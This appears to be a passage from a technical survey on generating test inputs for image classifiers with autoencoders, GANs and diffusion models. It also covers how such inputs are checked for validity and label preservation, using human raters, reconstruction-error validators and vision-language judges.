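| Step | Latent vector | Confidence in "9" | Confidence in "4" | Fitness |
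|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | (0.50, −1.20, 0.80, 0.10) | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Parent B | (0.90, −0.70, 0.30, 2.90) | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Crossover after the second number | (0.50, −1.20, 0.30, 2.90) | | | |
| Mutation with ε = (0.4, −1.1, 0.2, 2.0) | (0.54, −1.31, 0.32, 3.10) | | | |
| Clamping | (0.54, −1.31, 0.32, 3.00) | 0.45 | 0.48 | −0.03 |

The fitness is now negative, so the search stops and returns the image. If no candidate in a round improves on the best fitness so far, the search doubles δ for the next round, which helps it escape a region where small changes have no effect. It resets δ as soon as the fitness improves.

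This procedure needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its weights. It relies on small steps and clamping to keep the images plausible. Clamping is a weak safeguard because it treats each latent number separately. A vector of 100 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution has a length of about 10. A vector of 100 threes has a length of 30 and would pass the clamp, although the decoder's training would almost never have included anything like it.

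The search's success depends heavily on the starting value of δ. Maryam and colleagues measured the range of each generator's latent values and set δ to either a ten-thousandth or a thousandth of it. With the smaller value, the search changed the classifier's prediction for only 4 of the MNIST autoencoder's 99 usable seeds. With the larger value, it succeeded for all 99, and the success rate was close to 100% for every generator and dataset. These figures count every changed prediction, including those where the image became a smear or really turned into another digit.

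Over all generators and tasks, the search discarded 392 of 1,500 seeds because the classifier got them wrong at the outset. These possible failures took few images to find. On CIFAR-10, the classifier got 13 of the diffusion model's 100 seeds wrong, or about one in eight. With the larger step, the search then took an average of 14 rounds of 25 images, or about 350 images, to change the classifier's answer for one of the remaining seeds. Some of the 13 were probably bad pictures, but so were many of the images that the search found. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore show people the discarded seeds too.

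### Looking for the nearest change

A search can also continue after the first wrong answer and look for the one closest to the seed. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, introduced a method of this kind that searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The genetic algorithm in their longer paper, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, starts from an encoded test image x₀ and minimises

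fitness(x) = ∞ if the classifier's answer has not changed, and otherwise the distance between E(x) and E(x₀)

where E is the encoder. The method needs only the classifier's answers. However, the fitness gives no guidance until at least one candidate has changed the answer, so the first set of random variants has to spread widely enough to include one.

From then on, the search tries to move back towards the seed. It shrinks its mutations by 30% whenever progress stops, whereas Maryam and colleagues enlarge theirs. It also resets randomly chosen latent numbers to their original values, which removes changes that the wrong answer did not depend on.

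The 2020 paper compared searching the latent space with searching the pixels directly. The goal of both searches was an image with a given "surprise adequacy", a measure of how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with its activity on the training images. The two searches reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced an image that looked like television static, while the latent search produced a recognisable digit.

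SINVAD's images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and people found them harder to assign to one class than FGSM images made from the same digits. Such images are useful for studying which classes a network confuses. Kang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some training images and found that SINVAD exposed the problem sooner than the ordinary test set did. The images are less useful for collecting clear mistakes, since a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 has no obvious correct label.

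Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had earlier used a GAN to look for the smallest change to an image's latent vector that would change the classifier's answer. Because a GAN has no encoder, they trained a separate network, the inverter, to estimate a real image's latent vector. Their program drew 5,000 random vectors within a small distance of that estimate, decoded them, and checked whether any changed the answer. If none did, it widened the distance by 0.01 and tried again. Another version started with a wide range and repeatedly narrowed it, which made the search about four times as fast.

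The method needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on classifiers that have no gradients. Zhao and colleagues used it on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and on LeNet, an early neural network for digits. They ran a small pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. People said 88% of the images made to fool the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made to fool LeNet. In a comparison with FGSM on LeNet, people judged the latent method's changes more natural in 78% of responses.

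LeNet's lower score suggests a general difficulty: as classifiers improve, more of the nearest changes that alter their answers are likely to change the true class too. LeNet was the more accurate classifier, at 98.7% against 90.5%, and the search had to move further in latent space to change its answer, by 1.61 on average instead of 1.24. Zhao and colleagues found the same relation between accuracy and distance across 80 classifiers and proposed using the distance to compare classifiers without labelled data. A search against a perfect classifier, though, would succeed only by turning the digit into a different one, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the true class did change in some of their cases.

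Later work applied label-only search to larger images. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) describes a search over the latent vectors of StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic high-resolution images. The search is designed to use few queries to the classifier.

### Searching for uncertainty

Byun and colleagues searched for images that made the classifier uncertain, assuming that uncertain answers are more often wrong. They measured uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. With dropout on, running the same image through the network several times gives slightly different answers, and the spread σ of those answers measures the uncertainty. The method requires no gradients, but the evaluator must be able to run the network with dropout on, which an ordinary web service does not allow.

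Their score for a latent vector u is a weighted sum of two parts:

score(u) = w₁ · (e^σ − 1)/(e^σ + 1) + w₂ · Σ e^(−uᵢ²)

The first part rises from 0 towards 1 as the uncertainty grows. The second is a plausibility term, to which each latent number contributes 1 at zero and almost nothing far from zero. Without this term, the search might move to places where the decoder has had little training. With two latent numbers, for example, the point (3, 3) is about 3,000 times less probable under the standard normal distribution than (1, 1).

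To maximise the score, they used particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate vectors moves through the latent space and each vector's movement depends on its own course and the group's. They compared this search with random sampling from the same decoder, collecting 1,000 apparent failures with each method.

| Dataset | Method | Images generated | Time | Apparent failures people accepted, of 1,000 |
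|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random sampling | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 |
| MNIST | Search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random sampling | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 |

On MNIST, the search raised the proportion of images with a wrong answer from 0.3% to 30%. But measuring uncertainty was so slow that the search took three times as long, and people rejected more than two thirds of its results. Byun and colleagues concluded that random sampling was much more effective, at least with this score. The plausibility term evidently did not prevent the search from favouring poor images. These decoders were very fast, however. With a slow generator, the search might take less time than random sampling, but the quality of its images would not improve.

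### Gradient ascent through the decoder

An evaluator who has the classifier's weights can calculate which way to move instead of trying random changes. The aim is to find a latent vector that maximises

J(z) = L(f(G(z)), y) − λ‖z‖²

Here L is the classifier's loss on the decoded image for the intended class y, ‖z‖² is the sum of the squares of the latent numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step moves z a short distance uphill:

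z ← z + η · (∇L − 2λz)

where η is the step size and ∇L contains the rate at which the loss rises with each latent number.

Generating the whole image therefore still uses gradients. To calculate ∇L, backpropagation first finds how the loss changes with each pixel, which is the same gradient that FGSM uses. It then continues back through the decoder to find how each latent number affects those pixels. This method therefore searches the space of latent vectors rather than the space of pixels, as FGSM does. If brightening a single pixel in the corner would raise the loss, FGSM brightens it. The latent search can brighten it only by changing a latent number that controls it, along with whatever else that number changes.

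The procedure needs access to the full network, and both the classifier and the decoder must be differentiable. A decoder that calls a conventional graphics program is usually not differentiable.

The penalty keeps the search from moving further and further from the centre of the latent space. Suppose the loss rises by 0.6 for every unit increase in one latent number. With λ at 0.1, the search stops increasing that number at 3, because the penalty there rises as fast as the loss. With λ at 0.05, it continues to 6, far beyond almost any value the decoder was trained on.

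This penalty has a drawback in larger latent spaces. It is smallest at z = 0, but ordinary latent vectors of 100 numbers have a length of about 10, so a strong penalty pulls them towards the centre and makes the images more typical, much as truncation does. An alternative is to penalise the distance from the starting vector.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a version of this alternative. They trained a GAN together with an auxiliary classifier c, which learned to label both real and generated images. Starting from a random vector, they then minimised a loss with three parts:

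loss = −log f(target class) + λ₁ · (movement beyond ε) − λ₂ · log c(intended class)

The first part steers the search towards images to which the classifier under test gives a particular wrong answer. The second is zero while every latent number stays within ε of its starting value and grows once any of them moves further. It was mainly meant to add variety, since without it every search might end at the same image. The third part favours images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to the intended class. Agreement from a second classifier does not ensure that an image looks realistic to people, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, so Song and colleagues still needed human raters.

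Five crowd workers labeled each image, choosing any class or saying that it belonged to none. On real MNIST digits, the majority answer matched the official label 99.6% of the time. For images generated to fool adversarially trained networks, workers chose the intended class for 85.2% of the digits, 84.2% of the house numbers and 91.1% of the faces (classified by gender). PGD, an attack that repeats small FGSM steps, fooled the same three networks on 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of images. These percentages are not directly comparable, because PGD was limited to small changes but could produce any wrong answer. Still, training against pixel changes gave little protection against the generated images.

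Song and colleagues also ran five other classifiers on the generated digits that people had accepted. These classifiers labelled between 77% and 95% of the digits correctly, so most of the failures were specific to the network used in the search. In another test, workers saw a generated digit beside a real one and picked out the generated digit about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the images were therefore valid but not fully realistic.

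*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that adversarial training quickly defended a classifier against this attack, because the GAN stays fixed and the classifier can learn to label the images in the attack's search space correctly. The paper's own method, which continues to train the GAN against the classifier, still succeeded. A classifier that withstands a search through one decoder may therefore still fail on images from another.

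### Why pixel guarantees do not apply

Some defences come with certificates, which are mathematical proofs that changing a particular image by up to ε per pixel cannot make the classifier give a wrong answer. Song and colleagues examined two such defences, and the stronger one had certificates for 94.2% of the MNIST test digits with ε at 0.1, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

They then generated 1,000 misclassified digits of each class against each defence. People assigned 88.8% of the digits made against the stronger defence to the intended class, and 86.6% of those made against the weaker one. They assigned only about half of the 1s to the intended class.

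These results are consistent with the certificates, because each certificate covers only the images within 0.1 per pixel of one test digit. A newly generated digit usually lies outside all of these regions. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can change some pixels by ten times the permitted amount, and two people's 9s differ by far more than a one-pixel shift.

Certifying a generated image proves that the classifier gives the same answer for all nearby images, not that the answer is correct. If the classifier is wrong about the generated image, the proof shows only that it is wrong about the neighbours too. Checking the answer requires the image's true class, which no calculation on the classifier can supply.

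Attackers can also exceed the limit with pixel changes, but the result is easier to spot. Song and colleagues strengthened PGD until it fooled the weaker defence about as often as their own method did, which took an ε of 0.31. Workers then picked out the altered digits 92.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the generated ones.

### Sampling from a posterior

The searches above aim for the highest or lowest value of some score. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, instead draw a varied sample of plausible images on which the classifier has a chosen level of confidence. They do this with a posterior distribution, which combines how probable a latent vector is in general with how well its image meets the target. If the target is 100% confidence in class c, the posterior is

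p(z | target) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(confidence in c − 1)² / 2σ²)

The factor p(z) is the standard normal density, which keeps the images plausible. The second factor is 1 when the classifier is completely confident in c and falls quickly as its confidence drops. With σ at 0.05, as in the experiments, it is about 0.61 at 95% confidence, 0.14 at 90%, and practically zero at 50%.

The program can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk. At each step, it proposes a small move from its current vector and compares the posterior at the two points. It always accepts a move to a higher value, and it accepts a move to a lower value with probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. Suppose a move raises the confidence from 90% to 95% but also increases ‖z‖² from 20 to 22. The gain in confidence multiplies the posterior by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and the loss in plausibility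 multiplies it by e^−1, or about 0.37. The product is about 1.6, so the program accepts the move. Over a long walk, it visits regions in proportion to their posterior probability.

The random walk needs only confidence scores. If gradients are available, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is more efficient because it uses them to propose longer moves that it is still likely to accept.

A classifier can be both confident and correct, so Booth and colleagues searched for confident mistakes by leaving the target class out of the generator's training data. For example, they trained a GAN on MNIST without any 1s, then sampled images that the classifier labelled "1" with high confidence. These included thin 8s. The label "1" should be wrong for every such image, though someone still has to check that the GAN hasn't produced a 1 anyway.

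This procedure can find errors that a search of low-confidence regions would miss. On Fashion-MNIST, it revealed that the classifier was likely to label chunky shoes as bags. This problem did not show up in the test set, where the classifier mistook no ankle boots for bags and the only "sneaker" it confidently labelled a bag was actually a mislabelled bag. Wrong labels were common among confident errors. Of the 84 MNIST test digits that the classifier got wrong with more than 85% confidence, 60 were mislabelled.

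Booth and colleagues also looked for ambiguous images by targeting 50% confidence for each of two classes. They found examples for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits, while the 10,000 test digits included examples for only 10 pairs. The search worked with an autoencoder but failed with a GAN. They attribute the failure to the GAN's sharper images, on which the classifier was consistently confident. So a search may find no ambiguous images because the generator cannot produce any.

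In another experiment, Booth and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on house numbers and tested on MNIST. One had also adapted to unlabelled MNIST digits, which raised its accuracy from 61% to 71%. They then generated digits on which each classifier was highly confident and labelled them by hand. The adapted classifier was correct on 71% of the digits generated for it, and the unadapted one on 80%. Adaptation had improved overall accuracy but had apparently also made the classifier overconfident.

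The main disadvantage is the amount of computation. The researchers took 2,000 samples for each MNIST target at 1.18 seconds each, or about 40 minutes in total, and had to train a separate GAN for every class they removed. Successive samples in a random walk also resemble one another, so 2,000 samples contain far fewer than 2,000 distinct images. There is no general rule for when to stop, and they chose the number of samples based on their results and the computation required.

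### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image in many steps, so an evaluator can steer the image as it forms. The methods described here use the classifier's gradient and therefore need its weights.

*Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents RiskyDiff, the most detailed recent example. RiskyDiff uses a version of Stable Diffusion that takes a class name and an image embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises a picture's content. The embeddings come from CLIP, a model trained to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. The procedure has three stages.

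**Choosing an embedding.** The program computes the embeddings of a set of labelled validation images and fits a normal distribution to each class's embeddings. It also trains a small network to predict, from an embedding alone, whether the classifier under test will make a mistake. It then draws embeddings from the chosen class's distribution until this network predicts an error. This embedding, the starting point for the image, resembles those of real images in the class and is probably hard for the classifier.

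**Estimating the finished image.** At each denoising step, the program has a noisy latent image zₜ and the diffusion model's prediction ε of the noise in it. Rearranging the formula for adding noise gives an estimate of the final result:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε) / √aₜ

The program decodes this estimate into a picture x̂ because most classifiers were not trained on very noisy images, and their outputs on them would be unreliable.

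**Adjusting the direction.** The program then scores the picture:

S = L(f(x̂), y) + λ · (match between x̂ and the name of class y)

The first part rises as the classifier does worse. The second, which Yu and colleagues call the conformity score, rises as CLIP's embedding of the picture becomes more similar to its embedding of the class name. The program calculates the direction in which S rises fastest and changes the noise prediction so that the next step moves that way:

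new ε = ε − s · √(1 − aₜ) · ∇S / ‖∇S‖

Dividing by the length of the gradient leaves only its direction, so s alone controls the strength of the push. In the experiments, s was 10 or 20 and λ was 0.0001.

Yu and colleagues compared RiskyDiff with two earlier diffusion methods, AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff. The table gives the percentage of generated images for which the classifier's answer differed from the requested class. For each dataset, the range covers four classifiers. PACS and NICO++ contain pictures in different styles or settings.

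| Dataset | AdvDiff | AdvDiffuser | RiskyDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 44–47 | 77–83 | 79–86 |
| ImageNet | 11–23 | 51–69 | 68–72 |
| PACS | 15–33 | 15–31 | 19–57 |
| NICO++ | 13–19 | 28–39 | 39–41 |

In experiments on NICO++, choosing difficult embeddings and following the gradient each raised the error rate, and using both raised it further. The method did not need much validation data. With a tenth of the data, one classifier's error rate fell only from 41.2% to 39.4%.

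These rates measure disagreement with the requested class, and the main paper gives no human ratings of whether the images kept that class. Its evidence that they did is indirect. The images had lower FID scores than those of the earlier methods when compared with real images the classifier had got wrong, and adding them to the training data improved accuracy. The paper also shows cats made by all three methods, and one of AdvDiffuser's looks more like a tiger. This evidence favours RiskyDiff over the other two, but an evaluator cannot use it to work out what share of the 68–72% on ImageNet are confirmed failures. CLIP can also misjudge the class, and the gradient can steer images towards its mistakes as well as those of the classifier under test.

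Diffusion guidance can also produce images that are little more than ordinary pictures with a pixel perturbation added. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, compared images made with and without a classifier's gradient and found that the two could be almost identical. They suggest that the diffusion model pulls the image towards natural pictures while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest wrong answer, and that the easiest compromise is often an FGSM-like pattern that nobody can see. Such an image looks realistic, but the classifier fails on it for a reason that would seldom arise in use.

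Their remedy has two parts. The first uses the fact that rotating, cropping or shifting an image often stops a pixel perturbation from working. NatADiff applies several such changes to the estimated image, averages the classifier's outputs, and takes the gradient of the average. This weakens the pull towards fine patterns, but on its own it did not lead the model to natural failures. Collins and colleagues therefore added a second part, adversarial boundary guidance, which steers the image partly towards the true class and partly towards a combination of the true class and the wrong one.

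Collins and colleagues based NatADiff on a common cause of real errors. A classifier that relies on a sea background to recognize sharks may fail on a shark lying on sand, and adding features of another class can trigger the same kind of mistake. They report that NatADiff fooled the classifier it was guided by about as often as the best existing attacks did, and that its images fooled other classifiers much more often. They also found that the images were closer to real test errors, as measured by FID. But mixing two classes makes it harder to say what the picture shows, so human checks are especially important.

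For RiskyDiff too, it is useful to check whether the images fool other classifiers. On ImageNet images made to fool ResNet-50, that network had an error rate of 71.5%, and three others had error rates of 39–43%. The images that fool all four networks may be hard to classify, or they may not show the intended class. Some of the others probably depend on quirks of ResNet-50. An evaluator can look for hidden perturbations by shifting or cropping each failure slightly and running the classifier again, or by generating the same image without guidance and comparing the two.

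### Choosing a procedure

Random sampling is the sensible first step, whatever access the evaluator has. A batch of a thousand images gives a rough rate of disagreement, and dividing the rendering time per image by that rate gives the average time needed to find an apparent failure. If each image takes a millisecond and one in 300 produces a disagreement, finding an apparent failure takes about a third of a second. Byun and colleagues needed roughly two seconds to check one, so there is little reason to use a more complicated method in this case. If each image takes one second, finding an apparent failure takes five minutes, and a search may be worthwhile.

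If the classifier returns only its predicted labels, an evaluator can still use the methods of Zhao and colleagues and of Kang and colleagues, but these tend to find borderline images. If it also returns confidence scores, the evaluator can use the evolutionary search of Maryam and colleagues. This search is most useful for finding a failure near each of a chosen set of seeds, such as 9s with a particular slant, because random sampling gives no control over where failures appear. It renders many images for each failure, so it is a poor replacement for sampling when the goal is only to produce more failures.

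Posterior sampling is best suited to finding confident mistakes, if the evaluator can do the long runs and train a generator without the class in question. It also shows a wider range of the classifier's behaviour than a search that returns one image per seed.

An evaluator with access to the classifier's weights can use gradient ascent when the images are small and the decoder is fast, or guided diffusion for photographs, which simple decoders reproduce poorly. Both methods can exploit peculiarities of one network, so the evaluator should run a second, independently trained classifier on the results. If the second classifier gets an image right, the first may have failed because of a weakness of its own, which is worth knowing about, or because the image contains an invisible pattern. The shifting and cropping test may reveal such a pattern.

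## Checking that a generated input is valid and keeps its label

A search can turn an image meant to show a 9 into a 4 or a smear, so a changed prediction does not prove that the classifier made an error. A person or another program has to judge what each image shows. Riccio and Tonella point out that few builders of test generators had asked people to make these judgments, and that their study was the first to use human judgments to compare several kinds of generator.

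### Five generators and 220 raters

They chose five published generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels of an existing image. DeepXplore changes the brightness of the whole picture, covers part of it with a patch of random pixels, or alters random squares, while DLFuzz adds noise that makes an error more likely. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use a generative model. SINVAD adds random amounts to the latent vector, and Feature Perturbations changes the values that the generator's first layers compute, keeping them within the range observed during training. DeepJanus, which has no neural generator, converts a digit into a set of curves, moves their control points, and draws the result as an image.

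Riccio and Tonella ran all five generators on MNIST and on the house numbers in SVHN. They ran all but DeepJanus on ImageNet, because they found no good way to describe a photograph as curves. The intended class was always 5 for the digit tasks and pizza for ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, for a total of 1,080.

Two raters, from a pool of 220 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten numerals or an option saying that the image was not a digit of the right kind. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to list, so for those images they chose between the expected class, the class the classifier had predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both raters gave it a class and invalid if both rejected it,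 and dropped it if the raters disagreed.

| Task | Generator | Images with agreement | Valid, % of these | Label kept, % of valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93 of 100 | 81 | 92 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99 of 100 | 100 | 99 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 96 of 100 | 100 | 58 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 94 of 100 | 99 | 54 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96 of 100 | 100 | 93 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68 of 100 | 77 | 79 |
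| SVHN | DLFuzz | 73 of 100 | 96 | 50 |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 74 of 100 | 90 | 9 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 75 of 100 | 81 | 46 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 76 of 100 | 61 | 9 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 20 of 20 | 90 | 94 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 20 of 20 | 100 | 95 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 10 of 20 | 60 | 83 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 20 of 20 | 100 | 100 |

Validity alone is a poor test of a generated input. People accepted 90% of SINVAD's generated images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, a 5. That leaves about six confirmed failures from 100 images that the program had reported as errors. In many of the others, the classifier may have read the new digit correctly.

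SINVAD probably changes labels less often than the 9% suggests, though. DLFuzz kept the label of only half its valid house numbers, even though the noise it adds should seldom turn a 5 into another digit. SVHN pictures are small, and some include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread many of the original photographs too. Ratings of the unaltered photographs would have shown how often this happened. SINVAD's 9% is better compared with DLFuzz's 50% than with 100%, and it is still very low. On MNIST, where the originals are easy to read, the figures were 58% for SINVAD and 99% for DLFuzz.

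Dropping the images on which the raters disagreed also makes the generators look better than they were. It removed about a quarter of the house numbers and half of SINVAD's 20 ImageNet pictures. SINVAD's 60% validity on ImageNet is six of the remaining ten images, but both raters accepted only 30% of the original 20.

The ImageNet results suggest that the search can matter as much as the decoder. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations used the same pretrained generator, BigGAN, but people accepted every picture from Feature Perturbations. Riccio and Tonella think this is because Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within their normal range, whereas SINVAD has no such limit. This limit does not protect the label, since Feature Perturbations kept only 54% of its labels on MNIST. The ImageNet comparison is also small, with 20 pictures of a single class per generator.

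### Does pixel noise win?

On handwritten digits, DLFuzz produced about 98 confirmed failures from 100 images, and SINVAD produced at most 56. On these figures, an evaluator who wanted as many confirmed failures as possible would choose DLFuzz. This is a serious objection to decoders, whose supporters recommend them for producing meaningful failures.

But the raters judged only what each picture showed. Nobody asked them whether a 5 covered in grey noise could have come from a scanner, even though every MNIST digit has a clean black background. The comparison therefore shows that pixel noise is better at keeping labels, but it doesn't show which method produced more corner cases.

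Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the two methods. A generative model would make new images, a check would remove the invalid ones, and a pixel method would then add imperceptible noise until the classifier failed. The images would have reliable labels, but the classifier would still be failing because of the noise, which is the problem decoders were meant to avoid.

Kang and colleagues, who developed SINVAD, interpret ambiguous images quite differently. They argue that a search through all of pixel space can fool a network without changing what people see, whereas a search confined to realistic images can only succeed by finding an image that is truly confusing. On this view, human confusion is evidence that the search stayed among realistic images. They recruited about 300 people for each of two datasets, MNIST and a set of handwritten letters. Each person rated how much an image resembled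 its original class and the competing class, from 1 to 5 in both cases. The confusion score was

confusion = 5 − |rating for one class − rating for the other|

A clear 7, rated 5 as a "7" and 1 as a "9", scores 1 for confusion, while an image rated 3 for both scores 5. Static rated 1 for both would also score 5, so Kang and colleagues also added the two ratings together. The sum averaged 6.12 for SINVAD's MNIST images, close to the 6.24 for real digits, which suggests that the images were not meaningless. Among images made from the same seed, SINVAD's was the most confusing 55% of the time for digits and 58% of the time for letters.

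These results support the claim that SINVAD's images look like digits. They also help explain why only 58% of its MNIST images kept their label, which is roughly what one would expect from images near the boundary between two classes.

### Validators based on reconstruction error

Human ratings take time, so researchers have tried to automate the check. DAIV and SelfOracle, the two validators that Riccio and Tonella tested, use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder should reconstruct images less accurately when they differ from its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an invalid image.

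Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced the method that became known as DAIV. Its decoder produces an expected value μ and a spread σ for each pixel instead of a single brightness. The validator then calculates how probable the actual image x is under these values. With a normal distribution for each pixel, and leaving out a constant, the score is

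fidelity = −Σ [(x − μ)² / 2σ² + ln σ]

To set the threshold, the evaluator needs a second dataset of things that are certainly invalid. Dola and colleagues used clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST for a digit classifier and CIFAR-10 photographs for house numbers. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With valid images as the positive class, precision is the share of accepted images that are valid, and recall is the share of valid images that the validator accepts. The best thresholds scored 0.99 on MNIST and 0.94 on SVHN. But telling digits from trousers is much easier than telling a strange 9 from a smear, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that the validator works well on generated images.

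SelfOracle needs no invalid examples. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced it to monitor the images from a car's camera and bring the car to a safe state if they become too unfamiliar. It smooths the reconstruction errors over time so that a single odd frame does not set off an alarm. For single test images, the evaluator fits a Gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, to the reconstruction errors on the training data. The threshold is the error above which a chosen fraction of the distribution lies. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, so the validator should reject about one ordinary image in 10,000.

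They report that the two validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, and call this a good match. Their detailed counts are less encouraging. The table totals them across all generators, for images on which both raters agreed.

| Task | Valid according to people | of which DAIV rejected | of which SelfOracle rejected | Invalid according to people | of which DAIV rejected | of which SelfOracle rejected |
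|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 459 | 138 | 60 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN | 296 | 78 | 47 | 70 | 40 | 29 |
| ImageNet | 64 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A program that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. On MNIST, the validators rejected many good digits and none of the 19 bad ones. Most of the bad ones came from DeepXplore, which had made some images almost entirely white or black, and an autoencoder can probably rebuild a nearly blank image easily. On SVHN, all of SelfOracle's correct rejections were DeepJanus images, but it rejected 75 of that generator's 76 images, both good and bad.

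The validators make errors on good digits because of how their scores work. Suppose 600 background pixels are slightly grey, at 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the autoencoder rebuilds them as black. The squared error rises by 600 × 0.1², or 6, although people can still read the digit easily. DAIV can be stricter still because it divides by the expected spread, σ. If σ for a background pixel is 0.02, a value of 0.1 lowers the fidelity by 12.5 for that pixel alone. This may partly explain why DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people accepted, while SelfOracle rejected none. Neither validator checks the label, and a 9 that has turned into a neat 4 hardly raises the error because the autoencoder can rebuild 4s.

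On ImageNet, both validators accepted everything, including SINVAD pictures made of patches of unrelated elements, which people described as showing no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns many small features, such as edges and textures, and can rebuild almost any image from them. DAIV's invalid examples were photographs of celebrities, which the autoencoder also rebuilt well, so no threshold cleanly separated valid from invalid examples.

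### Judging a generator with its own kind

The counts are worst for images from generative models. Across the three tasks, people rejected 26 images made by SINVAD or Feature Perturbations, and both validators accepted all 26. A stricter threshold for SelfOracle might have caught a few, but it would also have rejected more good images. This result is to be expected because the generator learned to produce the patterns in the training data and the validator learned to accept them. If both learned from the same images, the validator is likely to miss the same flaws that the generator fails to avoid.

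Dola and colleagues' experiment is an even clearer case of this circularity. They added the autoencoder's probability to DeepXplore's objective, to steer the search towards images with a high probability, and kept only the images that passed the autoencoder's threshold. They report that this produced only valid inputs, and 5.6 times as many on MNIST as ordinary DeepXplore. But the threshold had already removed any image that the autoencoder would classify as invalid, and nobody showed the remaining images to people. The result is evidence of a more efficient search for images that pass this autoencoder's threshold. Some of them may pass because they exploit weaknesses in the autoencoder, just as FGSM exploits weaknesses in a classifier.

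To test how much their results depended on the choice of model, they repeated their check of existing generators with PixelCNN++, which estimates an image's probability one pixel at a time. The autoencoder had classified 36–46% of DLFuzz's images as invalid for three of the MNIST classifiers and less than 1% for a fourth. PixelCNN++ classified all of them as invalid. In Riccio and Tonella's later study, whenever people agreed about a DLFuzz digit, they judged it valid.

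These validators can also reject the images most useful to an evaluator. An autoencoder trained without any European 7s with a crossbar may reject one, and the classifier may fail on it for the same reason. An image's difference from the training data is some evidence that it is unrealistic, as with DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, which were legible but looked nothing like photographs. That evidence is inconclusive because rare real inputs also differ from the training data.

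### Validators that learn from people

One remedy is to train the validator on human judgements. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues did this in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) for a company that looks for defects in photographs of power lines. The company had photographs from Korea and wanted to test its system for Canadian weather, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow. People found only 54% of the resulting images valid. Some had so much snow that nobody could have seen a defect.

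The HiL-TV validator compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, including autoencoder error and the similarity of the images' edges and textures. A small classifier learns from labelled examples how to combine the measures. When its confidence is too low, it passes the image to a person, then retrains with the new label. On the power-line images, 96% of labels were correct when people labelled 19.5% of the images, and 99% were correct when they labelled 43%. To reach the same accuracy levels on a set of small CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 49% and 82% of them.

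These accuracy figures include the images that people labelled, which are correct by definition. When accuracy on the power-line images was 96%, the program had labelled 80.5% of them and made all the errors, so about 5% of its labels were wrong. That is still a large improvement on a single measure with a fixed threshold. With the same amount of human labelling, HiL-TV was considerably more accurate than a validator that used only autoencoder error.

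HiL-TV needs an original image to compare with, so it could check images from a search that starts from a known seed image, but not images generated from a random latent vector. It would also need human labels for images made by the same generator and search, because a validator trained on images with snow will not have learned what a broken digit looks like.

### Vision-language models as judges

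A vision-language model answers written questions about images, so a tester can ask it which class a generated image shows. Reconstruction error does not provide this information. The model has also usually been trained on far more varied data than the generator, which makes this check less circular.

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) used such a judge to check failures of other vision-language models on tasks such as answering questions about photographs. The judge receives the original input and its correct answer, and first checks whether the altered input still has the same answer. It then receives the tested model's output and checks whether it is wrong. The output can't influence the first check because the judge hasn't seen it yet. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures, and people agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of those it confirmed.

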